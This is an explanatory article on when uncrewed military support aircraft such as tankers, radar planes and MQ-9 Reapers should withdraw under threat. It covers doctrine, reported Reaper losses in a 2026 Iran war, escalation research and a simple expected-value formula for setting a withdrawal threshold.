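# Human or autonomous withdrawal decisions for uncrewed aircraft that cannot defend themselves

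## Uncrewed support aircraft and the decision to withdraw

Military support aircraft carry fuel for other aircraft, watch the sky with a large radar, study the ground or sea for hours, or relay radio messages between units that are out of each other's range. Air forces now give part of this work to uncrewed aircraft, which fly under remote control or under their own software. Few of them could fight off an attacker. Their main protection is to leave in time, so a person or a program has to decide when to go.

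In a hypothetical case with round numbers, an uncrewed tanker is circling over the sea while four fighters fly back to it to refuel. Each fighter has thirty minutes of fuel left, and the nearest runway is forty-five minutes away. Two unidentified aircraft turn towards the tanker. If they are hostile, they could attack it in fifteen minutes, but they could also be a patrol that flies out every morning and returns home. If the tanker stays and they attack, they destroy it, and the fuel it would have delivered that day and on later days is lost. If it leaves and the fighters cannot reach it, four pilots eject over water, possibly because of a harmless patrol. Watching for another ten minutes would probably show whether the aircraft are hostile, but would leave the slow tanker very little time to escape. If the uncrewed aircraft were a radar aircraft instead, its withdrawal would deprive the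 fighters of warning of approaching threats rather than fuel.

Military writers call such a tanker a high-value airborne asset, meaning an aircraft whose loss would seriously weaken the forces that rely on it. Under *JP 3-01*, the 2017 American joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, an aircraft qualifies if "the loss of even one could seriously impact United States warfighting capabilities" or would give the enemy a propaganda success. The four fighters are the supported force, which means any aircraft, ships or troops that depend on the asset for fuel, information or communications. The tanker is on station while it is where it can provide support.

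Withdrawal means leaving the station because of a threat; military texts also call it egress or retrograde. Aircraft leave for routine reasons too, chiefly low fuel, which everyone plans for. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), which lists the code words that American crews and controllers use on the radio, defines PLAYTIME as the time, in hours and minutes, that an aircraft can remain on station. A supported force can plan around a known playtime. A withdrawal cuts that time short with little notice, quite possibly while the supported force is dealing with the same enemy.

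### What "cannot defend itself" means

Aircraft that cannot defend themselves tend to have several weaknesses at once. Tankers and surveillance aircraft are built for endurance and load rather than speed, so a fighter can catch them. They are often large and show up on radar. Radar aircraft also transmit the whole time they are working, which an enemy can detect. *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that an enemy can detect America's crewed radar aircraft from far away because of their shape and active radar. Removing the crew changes neither feature. Many uncrewed aircraft also have few or no countermeasures, the jammers, flares and decoys that might spoil an incoming missile's aim.

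An armed aircraft can still belong to this class. The MQ-9 Reaper carries missiles and bombs, but they are mostly for ground targets and are no help against a fighter or missile battery that can shoot first from further away. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) mentions the Reaper, alongside the unarmed RQ-4 Global Hawk, as a source of video and still images of enemy air defences.

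In 2002 the Air Force fitted some Predators, the Reaper's smaller forerunners, with Stingers so that they could shoot back at attacking aircraft. Stingers are light heat-seeking missiles, normally fired from the shoulder. The Predators flew over the no-fly zone in southern Iraq, and that December an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter attacked one of them. Both aircraft fired, and the Iraqi missile destroyed the Predator. By the usual account, the Stinger had followed the heat of the incoming missile instead of the fighter. One fight with an improvised weapon doesn't prove that self-defence is hopeless. In a 2020 test a Reaper hit a target drone with a more capable air-to-air missile, although the drone was not shooting back.

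### How crewed aircraft stay alive, and who sends them away

Crewed tankers and radar aircraft have had this problem for decades, and air forces have settled ways of handling it. Planners first look for a station that is close enough for the work but within reach of few threats. They then add escorts. *JP 3-01* provides for fighters whose only job is to guard high-value assets, and the examples it gives of those assets are all crewed: AWACS and E-2 radar aircraft, JSTARS ground-surveillance aircraft, Rivet Joint signals-collection aircraft, and Compass Call jamming aircraft.

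Escort fighters succeed if their presence keeps the enemy away, even if they shoot nothing down. They also have to avoid chasing decoys or diversions, since that leaves the asset open to a second group of attackers. Escorts are in short supply because they usually come from the same pool of fighters as the rest of the air defence. On a long mission they may need a tanker themselves, which gives the enemy another slow aircraft to look for.

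If its escort is outnumbered or absent, an uncrewed aircraft that cannot defend itself has to be warned of threats in time to leave. The warning usually comes from outside the aircraft, often from an air battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft during an operation and sees more of the battle than any one crew does. Air battle managers often work from a radar aircraft or a ground station. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), a manual from a joint American doctrine centre, covers how such controllers manage aircraft and pass on warnings of enemy fighters and surface-to-air missiles. The controllers get some of their information from surveillance aircraft, including the uncrewed RQ-4, so an uncrewed aircraft may help to produce the warning that leads to its own withdrawal.

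Three calls in the brevity list describe ways to leave after a warning. They differ in how much support the aircraft can still provide. The right-hand column applies each call to the invented tanker.

| Call | Meaning in the brevity list | What it would mean for the four fighters |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | Carry on with the mission while moving off station because of a perceived threat, with the intention of going back to a planned position | They still get fuel, further back than they expected |
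| RETROGRADE | Withdraw while carrying out defensive procedures | They have to assume that refuelling has stopped for now |
| SCRAM | Immediate danger: get clear in the stated direction in order to survive, with no further support expected | They are on their own |

An early SLIDE does little harm to the supported force, and the later the decision, the more likely it is that SCRAM is the only call left. This is the practical case for moving early on weak evidence. The code words name the choices but don't specify how much danger should trigger each one, so the people on the radio have to judge that themselves.

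Authority over those people is divided by level. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the commander of the air component, who runs air operations for the whole joint force, should decide at the outset how much control of the air the campaign needs and how much risk is acceptable in getting it. The lowest level capable of carrying out the plan should then do so. The Air Force also warns against senior officers directing individual missions from a distance, because that arrangement may fail in a fast and crowded fight. For a threatened tanker, the decision should therefore fall to the battle manager or the aircraft's own crew, working within a risk level already set by someone more senior. The crew are important because they can still assess the situation and turn for home if they lose radio contact.

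### Close enough to be useful

None of this removes the underlying conflict, which CNAS calls "a tension between positioning and performance". CNAS gives the example of crewed radar aircraft in a war between the United States and China. Such an aircraft needs working radio links to the fighters it directs. Chinese forces would probably jam those links and might attack the satellites that carry some of them. To get through the jamming, the aircraft would have to move closer to the fighters, perhaps within direct line of sight, which would put it within reach of the weapons it was avoiding. Tankers face a simpler version of the same conflict. For every kilometre a tanker moves back, the fighters have to fly an extra kilometre each way, which uses up some of the fuel they collect.

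Returning to base isn't entirely safe either. CNAS notes that radar aircraft on the ground are vulnerable to ballistic missiles, and that most need long runways and special equipment, which rules out many small airfields. They would therefore have to fly from distant bases with tanker support, or wait until the missile threat had passed. Distant basing leaves less time on station per flight, and an aircraft that has withdrawn takes longer to return.

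CNAS offers three remedies. Crewed fighters can escort the radar aircraft. Uncrewed fighters of the type the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft could join them, adding sensors as well as protection. The radar aircraft could also fly forward only for short periods, timed to American attacks, instead of trying to hold a forward station all day. This last remedy changes the problem most, because every flight would include a planned withdrawal that the supported force knows about beforehand.

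It is unclear how well these remedies would work. The study describes the dangers as "mitigable" and argues for keeping crewed radar aircraft, at a time when the Pentagon has declined to commit to the new E-7 and is buying small numbers of E-2Ds to bridge the gap. It also recommends wargames to find out how well different escort packages protect the aircraft, which suggests that the question is unsettled. CNAS concedes that such adaptations "will never be perfect" and that planners will have to weigh the risk of each mission. The geometry is more certain than the remedies, and it applies whether or not the aircraft has a crew.

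### What changes with nobody aboard

An E-7 can carry as many as 19 specialist operators, and shooting it down would probably kill them and the pilots. When an uncrewed aircraft is shot down, the force loses money and capability but no crew. A commander can therefore keep it on station in conditions that would have sent a crew home. The lives in the supported force matter as much as before, so the balance shifts towards staying, by an amount that depends on who is relying on the aircraft at that moment.

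Situational awareness also changes when the crew is not on board. In the brevity list, SPIKE means that an aircraft's warning receiver has picked up the radar of a fighter that is tracking it or launching at it. A crew on board can act on that warning at once. An uncrewed aircraft may have a similar receiver, but either onboard software has to respond to the warning or the signal has to travel to an operator, who may be thousands of kilometres away with several other displays to watch. Operators also miss whatever the sensors aren't pointing at. However, they may have a better view of the wider battle than a crew would if they are connected to the air battle manager's picture.

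Remote control also depends on a radio or satellite connection, and operators call the loss of that connection a lost link. A pilot on board who loses radio contact can still decide whether to withdraw. Similarly, *JP 3-01* gives the commander of a ground-based air defence unit full responsibility for its weapons if the unit loses all contact with its headquarters. An uncrewed aircraft has no commander on board to take over, only the instructions that people loaded before the link failed. An enemy planning to attack a tanker has a strong reason to jam its link first, so the aircraft may well lose its link just as it comes under threat.

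### The aircraft concerned

The tanker is the MQ-25 Stingray, which Boeing is building for the US Navy to fly from aircraft carriers. A prototype passed fuel to a Navy fighter in 2021. The first flight of the version meant for service slipped from 2025 into 2026, so the tanker problem is still at the planning stage, and no fleet has a record of withdrawing these aircraft under threat.

Surveillance aircraft have been in service for much longer. The US Navy declared its MQ-4C Triton, which watches large areas of sea, ready for operations in 2023, and Australia has also bought it. The Triton was developed from the RQ-4 Global Hawk, which the US Air Force plans to finish retiring around 2027. NATO, Japan and South Korea fly their own Global Hawks. The Reaper has seen far more combat than either aircraft, and much of the public evidence on what happens when such an aircraft stays within reach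 of hostile air defences comes from its losses.

Uncrewed radar aircraft are mostly still planned. In 2025 General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, and the Swedish company Saab announced that they would put an early-warning radar on the MQ-9B, a later aircraft of the same family, and aimed to fly it in 2026. CNAS supports work on uncrewed sensing aircraft to supplement crewed ones, and notes that battle managers need not be on the same aircraft as the radar. If the radar aircraft is uncrewed, the managers must work elsewhere and receive its radar data over a link, so jamming can cut off their view of the attacker and their control of the aircraft at the same time.

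### Who or what makes the decision

There are three basic arrangements for deciding whether to withdraw. Under withdrawal by consent, the software may propose leaving, but the aircraft leaves only when a person approves. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". Under withdrawal unless vetoed, the aircraft leaves after a set time unless a person stops it, and the human is said to be "on the loop". Under delegated withdrawal, the software decides whether to leave, within limits that people set beforehand.

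The three arrangements differ most clearly when the operator does not respond. Suppose the software on the hypothetical tanker recommends leaving while the operator is busy or cut off. Under withdrawal by consent, the tanker stays where it is. Under the veto arrangement, it goes home once the set time runs out. Under delegated withdrawal, it leaves without waiting for an answer.

Whichever arrangement a commander picks, somebody has to choose a withdrawal threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the aircraft should leave. That choice involves a trade-off between mission success probability, the chance that the aircraft completes its task, and system survival probability, the chance that it comes back whether or not it completes its task. A tanker that withdrew from every unidentified aircraft would have a very high survival probability but might never deliver any fuel.

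## What is lost when the aircraft is shot down, and when it stays away

Anyone choosing a withdrawal threshold needs an idea of what is lost when an aircraft stays too long and when it leaves too early. The best public evidence comes from the MQ-9 Reaper. Houthi forces in Yemen and then Iran have brought down dozens of Reapers since late 2023, which gives some measure of the losses from staying. After a Russian fighter collided with a Reaper over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States kept its later flights further away, and they collected less intelligence. The Reaper is only a rough guide to tankers and radar aircraft, since it often works alone and fewer people may depend on it at any moment, but no uncrewed tanker has yet been used in war to provide direct evidence.

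### How many Reapers the United States has lost

The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, shot down their first Reaper in 2017 and many more after they began attacking Red Sea shipping in November 2023. Published counts of these losses differ. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* (April 2026) gives seven for spring 2025 alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* gives at least a dozen. The Washington Times (2026) counted 17 over nine years. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026), written for a site that campaigns against American military action, gives more than 20 for 2024 and 2025.

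A nine-year total can't be smaller than a two-year total of the same thing, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two define a loss differently. Houthi announcements may explain part of the gap. *Houthi rebels claim shooting down another US MQ-9 Reaper drone* (Gambrell, 2024) reports one such announcement, a spokesman's claim that a surface-to-air missile had hit a Reaper on 16 May 2024. A count that includes such claims will be higher than one limited to losses the US has confirmed.

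The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon had published no full account of its losses by mid-May, so the public totals come mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The earliest totals are in *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and in Martinez's ABC News story *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026). The latest is a New York Times figure from December, which iDNES.cz reported in Czech in *Írán dál útočí v Hormuzském průlivu. Pentagon stahuje drony odjinud*.

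Two of the best-known figures are less well supported than they seem. The figure of 24 appears in *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research arm of the Library of Congress. Its analysts had no access to classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) noted, and they took the figure from a single CBS News update. The figure of 45 came from the Washington Post, whose report also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The Congressional Research Service adopted that figure when it updated its list in October, so its 45 does not independently confirm the Post's count.

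| Reported in 2026 | Reapers lost in the Iran war | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 11 | Unconfirmed reports that CSIS included in a cost estimate for day 12 |
| 17 March | More than a dozen | Two officials, according to Martinez |
| 9 April | 24 | The CBS update that the Congressional Research Service later used |
| By 13 April | At least 16 | Task & Purpose, counting only aircraft downed over Iran |
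| July | Roughly 30 | A US defence official, according to The Jerusalem Post; only aircraft that Iran downed |
| 13 August | At least 45 | Three officials who spoke to the Washington Post |
| Early December | 51 | Officials who spoke to the New York Times |

Most of the rise is due to the war continuing. A ceasefire slowed the fighting in April, but some strikes resumed within weeks. The figures of 24 and 16 appeared within days of each other, so time doesn't explain the gap between them. The 16 are aircraft downed over Iran, while the 24 include losses of any kind. The Wall Street Journal was already reporting losses in the air and on the ground by mid-March, according to *US Has Lost About a Dozen MQ-9 Reaper Drones in Iran War*. Reapers that Iran hit at their bases could account for some of the eight-aircraft difference, but neither source gives a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how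 many.

Two different counts of losses come to 45. The August figure covers the Iran war alone. In June the Washington Times reached the same number for the whole Middle East since 2017 by adding 28 losses against Iran to its count of 17 in Yemen. The newspaper attributed the 28 to the Congressional Research Service, but the service's May list has 24, and 28 would not be consistent with the service's total of 42 aircraft of all types.

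Fleet numbers offer a rough check on the loss estimates. Lieutenant General David Tabor, a senior Air Force planner, told the Senate in May that about 135 Reapers remained. The Post put the Air Force's pre-war fleet at 165, which implies that 30 were gone by then and agrees well with the July estimate. But Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 182 at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, which makes the drop 47. The published figures don't explain the additional 17, which could have been retired or lost in accidents before the war. The often-repeated "quarter of the fleet" is 45 divided by 185, the Air Force's 165 plus 20 in the Marine Corps. With the December figure, the share is nearer 28 per cent. Neither calculation includes the Reapers that intelligence agencies fly.

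The Pentagon has called the New York Times report inaccurate, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon lashes out at 'inaccurate' report on hidden US drone losses* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim that 58 Reapers were lost, according to Press TV's *US has suffered far greater military losses in war on Iran* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media and the Guards are a party to the war, but their figure is only seven higher than the one American officials gave the Times. The same officials counted 18 lost MQ-1C Gray Eagles, a smaller Army aircraft. The Congressional Research Service had found only three in October, so a list built from public reports can lag well behind the officials' count.

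### What one aircraft costs

Published prices for a Reaper run from $16 million to $50 million, mainly because they include different equipment. A spokesman for the manufacturer, General Atomics, gave $16 million as the price per aircraft in the final batch of four, according to KVNU's *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed*. Task & Purpose found values between $13 million and $26 million in Air Force accident reports, and a Congressional Research Service estimate of $28 million. The Air Force gave the Post a range of $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. Major General Christopher Niemi told senators in May that a Reaper "can cost up to $50 million a copy" with some sensors, according to Breaking Defense.

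At those prices, 51 aircraft cost between about $0.8 billion and $2.6 billion. A withdrawal rule needs the price of the particular aircraft and its payload that day. A Reaper with a rare sensor could cost three times as much to lose as one with a basic camera, though the two may look identical on the controller's screen.

Even the correct price would understate the loss, because General Atomics has closed the MQ-9A production line. The company told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Chief*) that it had fewer than ten new or company-owned aircraft to offer. Retired aircraft can be refurbished, but otherwise the nearest substitute is the larger MQ-9B, which costs around $30 million for a standard aircraft. Altman reported in *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* that the Air Force has been buying what it can.

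The effect of the shortage is disputed. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* compares the 135 remaining aircraft with a stated minimum of 189. However, the fleet was already below that minimum before the war, and Tabor told the Senate in May that it had still met every combat requirement. By December the Pentagon was moving drones to the Middle East from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. The loss of a Reaper near Iran therefore also leaves a commander elsewhere with one fewer aircraft for surveillance, even though that commander had no say in whether the Reaper should stay.

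Iran pays far less for each attempt. TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* gives an estimated price of $20,000 to $90,000 for the 358, one of the missiles Iran has used. Iran could fire 100 of them at a single Reaper for at most $9 million. An enemy that can afford so many misses has little reason to stop trying, so a commander shouldn't expect the danger to ease just because the last few missiles failed.

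### Which losses an earlier departure could have prevented

A better withdrawal rule would have saved only some of these aircraft. An investigator could not tell which ones from the public totals, because they omit the cause of each loss, when anyone first noticed the threat, and the crew's orders.

Leaving early helps most when there is warning of an attack, such as a fighter turning towards the aircraft or a missile battery switching on its radar. Operators of some of the Reapers over Yemen and Iran may have had this kind of warning, but the published counts don't record how much time they had between the first warning and a hit.

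Missiles that find their targets by heat or with a camera give no such warning, because they emit no radar signal for a warning receiver to detect. Analysts generally describe the 358 as one of these missiles, and say it circles until its infrared sensors find a target. The operators may first learn of the attack when their screens go blank. Withdrawal can still help, but only if somebody orders it beforehand on other evidence, such as intelligence that launch teams have moved into the area. The number of Reapers shot down by these weapons is not public.

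The claim that some aircraft crashed after losing their link rests on only one unnamed official, the fourth who spoke to the Washington Post, which did not say how many crashed this way. The Jerusalem Post and DeCamp both took the claim from the Washington Post, so they add no independent evidence. It is also unclear whether Iranian jamming or an ordinary fault broke the connection. The claim is plausible, and if it is true, only instructions already on board could have brought those aircraft home.

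Air & Space Forces Magazine and TechRadar both report, again without numbers, that Iran hit other Reapers while they were parked. The record for crewed support aircraft is clearer and more relevant to tankers and radar aircraft. The Congressional Research Service lists seven KC-135 tankers and one E-3 radar aircraft as lost or damaged. Iranian attacks hit five of the tankers and the E-3 on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The other two tankers were involved in an incident over friendly airspace in which one crashed and its six crew died. The list includes no tanker or radar aircraft that enemy fire hit on station.

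That could mean that commanders kept these aircraft far enough back, or withdrew them early enough. The damage at Prince Sultan fits CNAS's warning that radar aircraft are vulnerable on the ground. If a rule sends a tanker back to a base under missile attack, the enemy may destroy it there instead of in the air.

A threat-based rule can't prevent accidents either. Task & Purpose found 12 Reapers lost to accidents since 2021, with causes including pilot error and a propeller that came off in flight. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a crew who remotely flew a Reaper without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing. American forces then destroyed the aircraft. The MQ-4C Triton on the Congressional Research Service's May list also had a mishap.

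Finally, some of the lost Reapers were probably on flights whose commanders expected to lose a few. Senior officers have openly defended the practice. The Air Force also went without a pod of flares, chaff and jammers that General Atomics sells for the Reaper, which might have reduced the risk. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that "no one has ever felt that it was worth the investment". If commanders accepted the risk deliberately, we can't conclude from the loss of an aircraft that anyone failed to withdraw it in time. They might have set the threshold for withdrawal in the wrong place, or what the aircraft did might have justified losing it.

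The public numbers don't show the size of each of these groups. Subtracting the 30 aircraft that Iran had downed by July from the 45 losses of all kinds reported in August leaves 15, but those would include ground losses, crashes and any aircraft that Iran shot down between the two reports. The Air Force could separate the groups using mission logs. Anyone judging a withdrawal rule needs that breakdown to avoid crediting the rule with aircraft it could not have saved.

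### What the Black Sea flights gave up

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea. By the American account, they stayed with it for at least half an hour and dumped fuel on it several times before one of them struck its propeller. The operators brought the damaged aircraft down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied any contact and blamed the crash on a sharp manoeuvre by the drone. The Pentagon then released video from the Reaper's camera that shows a fighter passing very close while releasing fuel and, after a break in the picture, one bent propeller blade.

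Here the operators clearly had time to react. Leaving might not have saved the aircraft, since a Reaper can't outrun an Su-27 and the Russian pilots could have followed it for some distance. They appeared to be harassing it rather than trying to shoot it down, and American crews had seen this before. A rule that ended every flight as soon as a fighter came close would have let Russia clear the area whenever it liked.

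The Reapers moved back anyway. CNN, citing American officials, reported later that month that the United States had shifted its drone flights further south, away from Crimea. One official said the new routes limited what the drones could collect. Satellites could fill some of the gap, but they spend less time over a target.

A surveillance aircraft captures much less detail from farther away. At twice the range, the same camera and lens put a quarter as many pixels on a ship. An analyst who could previously identify the equipment on deck might now be able to tell only what type of ship it is. Doubling the distance also cuts the strength of intercepted radio signals to a quarter in open air.

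The officials gave no figure for what the flights missed, and an outsider would struggle to produce one. A destroyed Reaper is recorded along with its price, but if a Russian ship leaves port and nobody photographs it, there may be no record of the missed sighting. Commanders who look only at recorded losses will therefore tend to keep the aircraft too far away.

A unit could correct for some of this by keeping its own record. For a surveillance aircraft, the unit could compare the aircraft's hours on station, the targets it was asked to watch and the targets it identified, before and after a move. For a tanker, the harm is easier to count: fuel not delivered, sorties cancelled, and fighters that had to divert or ditch. Some of the harm will still go unrecorded, because a supported force that expects the tanker to leave may plan shorter and less useful flights.

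### Whether losing an empty aircraft leads to less escalation

A shootdown can also widen a conflict, though the danger may be smaller when the aircraft has no crew. In June 2019, a surface-to-air missile fired from near Goruk, on Iran's coast, brought down a US Navy RQ-4A Global Hawk over the Strait of Hormuz (DroneXL, 2026). The two governments disagreed about whether the aircraft had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying publicly that the estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have hit a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby, with 35 people aboard, but chose not to.

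If both men were telling the truth, the absence of a crew influenced both which aircraft Iran shot at and how the United States replied. But politicians and commanders often have other reasons for restraint, and Trump still responded, though with milder measures than air strikes. He imposed new sanctions, and officials told reporters about a cyberattack on Iranian military systems.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the idea more systematically in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put groups of national security professionals through a simulated crisis in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. The scenarios differed only in whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, so he could compare the groups' responses and the reasons members gave each other. Groups that had lost a drone tended to choose more restrained responses,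 a pattern he called "remote-controlled restraint". He checked the results against a survey experiment and short historical cases.

The strength of this design is that it holds the rest of the scenario constant, whereas real shootdowns differ in too many ways at once. Its main weakness is that the players faced no grieving families, hostile press or coming election, any of which might push a real government to retaliate. Wargames also produce few independent results for the effort, since a whole group deliberates for hours to reach one set of decisions. A game about a single shootdown can't establish what happens after repeated shootdowns.

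The war with Iran is closer to that second situation. Iran shot down or otherwise destroyed American drones month after month, and iDNES.cz reports that Iranian leaders wanted to keep the fighting from becoming a full-scale war again. In the same weeks, American aircraft were attacking Iranian air defences and missile sites almost every other day. Nobody has shown publicly which of those strikes, if any, were retaliation for the loss of a drone.

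The restraint finding also implies that an enemy who expects a mild response to shooting down an empty aircraft has less reason to hold fire. The number of losses may rise even as the likely response to each one shrinks. The danger on station can therefore depend on whether a crew is aboard, so a commander using a withdrawal rule can't simply copy the threat estimate for a crewed aircraft and remove the crew's lives from the potential losses.

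### Whether an empty aircraft should take more risk

Cantwell makes the case for staying most bluntly. "Send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday," he told Task & Purpose. He had in mind the rescue of an F-15E crew from Iran in April, which by Trump's account took 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. The rescuers had to destroy two of their own MC-130J transports, worth more than $100 million each and together enough to buy a dozen Reapers at the manufacturer's price. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, has called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player". DeCamp quotes him telling Congress that no other aircraft had come close to its number of strikes, and that using it does not put "our folks at risk".

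The argument is strong where a Reaper replaces a crewed aircraft on a flight that somebody has to make, but weaker where the flight isn't necessary that day or the same picture could come from a safer distance. It also assumes that the force can afford the aircraft. *DIU and Air Force Collaborating on MQ-9A Follow-On* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes a solicitation in which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit calls relying on small numbers of aircraft that cost over $30 million, crewed or not, "unsustainable" against cheap anti-aircraft weapons. General Atomics, which sells the likeliest stopgap, disagrees and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that predictions of the Reaper's ineffectiveness were "simply wrong".

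The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different periods. On any one day, the uncrewed aircraft is the obvious one to risk, but a force that risks it every day for a year may run out and have to send crews instead. This depends on how fast replacements arrive, and at present almost none do.

With a tanker, a commander also has to consider the pilots waiting for fuel, like those of the four fighters in the earlier example. Having no crew aboard is a reason to accept more risk only as long as the extra time on station is likely to help someone.

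The Air Force hopes to ease the problem with a cheaper aircraft. In July 2026, it and the Defense Innovation Unit announced the Massed Modular Aircraft as a replacement for the Reaper. According to McDonald's *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*, Niemi told reporters in September that combat losses had sped up the discussion. He wants an aircraft that factories can produce in quantity and that the force can accept losing more often. Novelly's *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (2026) gives a planned price of $10 million for the airframe, excluding sensors and other systems. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, the aircraft is due to be in service by 2031.

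Those extras make the headline price hard to compare with a Reaper's. A commander will treat a $10 million airframe carrying a $30 million sensor as a $40 million aircraft. The modular design helps if crews can replace the expensive sensor with a cheaper payload on dangerous flights. The withdrawal threshold should then change with the payload, and whoever is running the flight needs to know what is on board.

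A short working life would also make losses easier to bear, because an aircraft that would soon have worn out anyway has less future service to lose. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports a planned life of around 100 missions. Suppose an aircraft with that life costs $10 million, and the enemy destroys it on one mission in every hundred. It will fly about 63 missions on average, which raises its cost per mission from $100,000 to roughly $160,000. At the same loss rate, a $30 million aircraft built for 1,000 missions will fly about 100 on average, and its cost per mission will rise tenfold, from $30,000 to $300,000. The loss rate and the figures for the more expensive aircraft are invented.

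*Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the programme has not yet decided how hard the new aircraft should be to shoot down. Better protection would let it stay longer under threat, but would also raise its price and make commanders more reluctant to risk it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Reaper fleet to grow by 2028 (*Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). If both plans hold, losing one aircraft will do the most harm in the next few years and less later, so a withdrawal threshold that suits 2026 will be too cautious by the early 2030s.

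Troops who rely on a drone to watch a road lose their view just as suddenly when a $10 million drone is shot down as when a $50 million one is. A lower price helps them only if the commander uses the savings to keep a second drone close enough to take over.

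## Calculating when the aircraft should leave

A commander can work out a withdrawal threshold by comparing leaving now with staying for one more period, say ten minutes, and then leaving. Staying provides ten more minutes of support, but it also gives the enemy more time to attack and may make the flight out more dangerous. The aircraft should stay only if the extra support is worth more than the extra risk.

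### The basic rule

Five quantities go into the comparison:

- *v* is the value of the support the aircraft would provide in the next period.
- *W* is the value of the aircraft.
- *p* is the chance that the enemy destroys it on station during that period.
- *r* is the chance that the enemy destroys it on the way out if it leaves now.
- *r′* is the same chance if it leaves one period later.

The two values must be in the same units. The examples below put the aircraft at 100 and measure everything else against that.

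If the aircraft leaves now, it gets home with probability 1 − *r*, so on average the force keeps *W*(1 − *r*). If it stays, the force gains *v*, but the aircraft then has to survive both the period on station and the later flight out. It does so with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r′*), which gives the force an average of *v* + *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r′*). Staying is better when the second total is larger than the first. Rearranged, that means staying when

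*v* > *W*[(1 − *r*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r′*)]

The square bracket is the amount by which waiting lowers the aircraft's chance of getting home.

Suppose a tanker is worth 100, ten minutes of its support is worth 2, and the flight out carries a 1 per cent risk whether it leaves now or later. The right-hand side becomes 99*p*, so the tanker should stay while *p* is below 2/99, or about 2 per cent. This threshold depends on the length of the period. Over an hour, the support would be worth 12 and the threshold would be about 12 per cent.

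Waiting usually makes the flight out more dangerous, because the attackers get closer. If *r′* rises to 3 per cent, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 97*p*. Even with no danger on station, the value of the support would then only equal the added expected loss from the riskier exit, so the tanker should leave now if *p* is above zero, however small it is.

The example so far has assumed that no aircraft are waiting for fuel. If two fighters are on their way to the tanker, each worth 80 with its pilot, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being lost if the tanker leaves, then leaving adds an expected loss of 16. Adding this to the 2 for ordinary support raises *v* to 18 and the threshold to about 18 per cent.

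| Situation | *v* | *r* | *r′* | Leave if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary support, exit getting more dangerous | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary support, escort arriving in ten minutes | 2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Two fighters need fuel | 18 | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Two fighters need fuel, exit getting more dangerous | 18 | 1% | 3% | 16% |

The needs of the supported force can affect the decision more than the threat does. The arrival of two fighters short of fuel multiplies the threshold by nine. It also nearly cancels the effect of the closing exit, which had determined the answer when the tanker was giving only routine support. If the air battle manager estimates *p* at 5 per cent and the exit risk is steady, the tanker should leave when it is giving routine support and stay when the fighters need it. Both answers would still be right if the true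 figure were 3 per cent or 12 per cent.

A tanker's own sensors can detect an approaching fighter, but they don't measure how much fuel remains in the aircraft it serves. Unless someone sends the tanker that information and keeps it up to date, an onboard program can do only the less important half of the calculation.

### Choosing the numbers

As the Reaper losses showed, the aircraft's value depends on its payload and on how easily the force can replace it. Doubling *W* roughly halves the threshold, so a rule that ignores the payload can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

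The danger on station, *p*, is the estimated probability that the approaching aircraft are hostile, multiplied by the estimated probability that they would destroy the tanker if they were. If there is one chance in ten that the two aircraft in the earlier example are hostile rather than a routine patrol, and hostile aircraft would destroy the tanker six times in ten, *p* is 6 per cent. Past losses alone can't supply these figures. To turn a count of destroyed Reapers into a risk per ten minutes, an analyst would also need to know how many hours the fleet had spent within range of the missiles.

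The formula also counts the full *v* even if the enemy destroys the aircraft during the period. This hardly matters for routine surveillance, since most of the pictures may have arrived before the loss, but it can matter a great deal for a tanker. If the tanker has to survive the whole period to deliver the fuel, *v* must be multiplied by 1 − *p*, which lowers the threshold for the two fighters from 18 to about 15 per cent.

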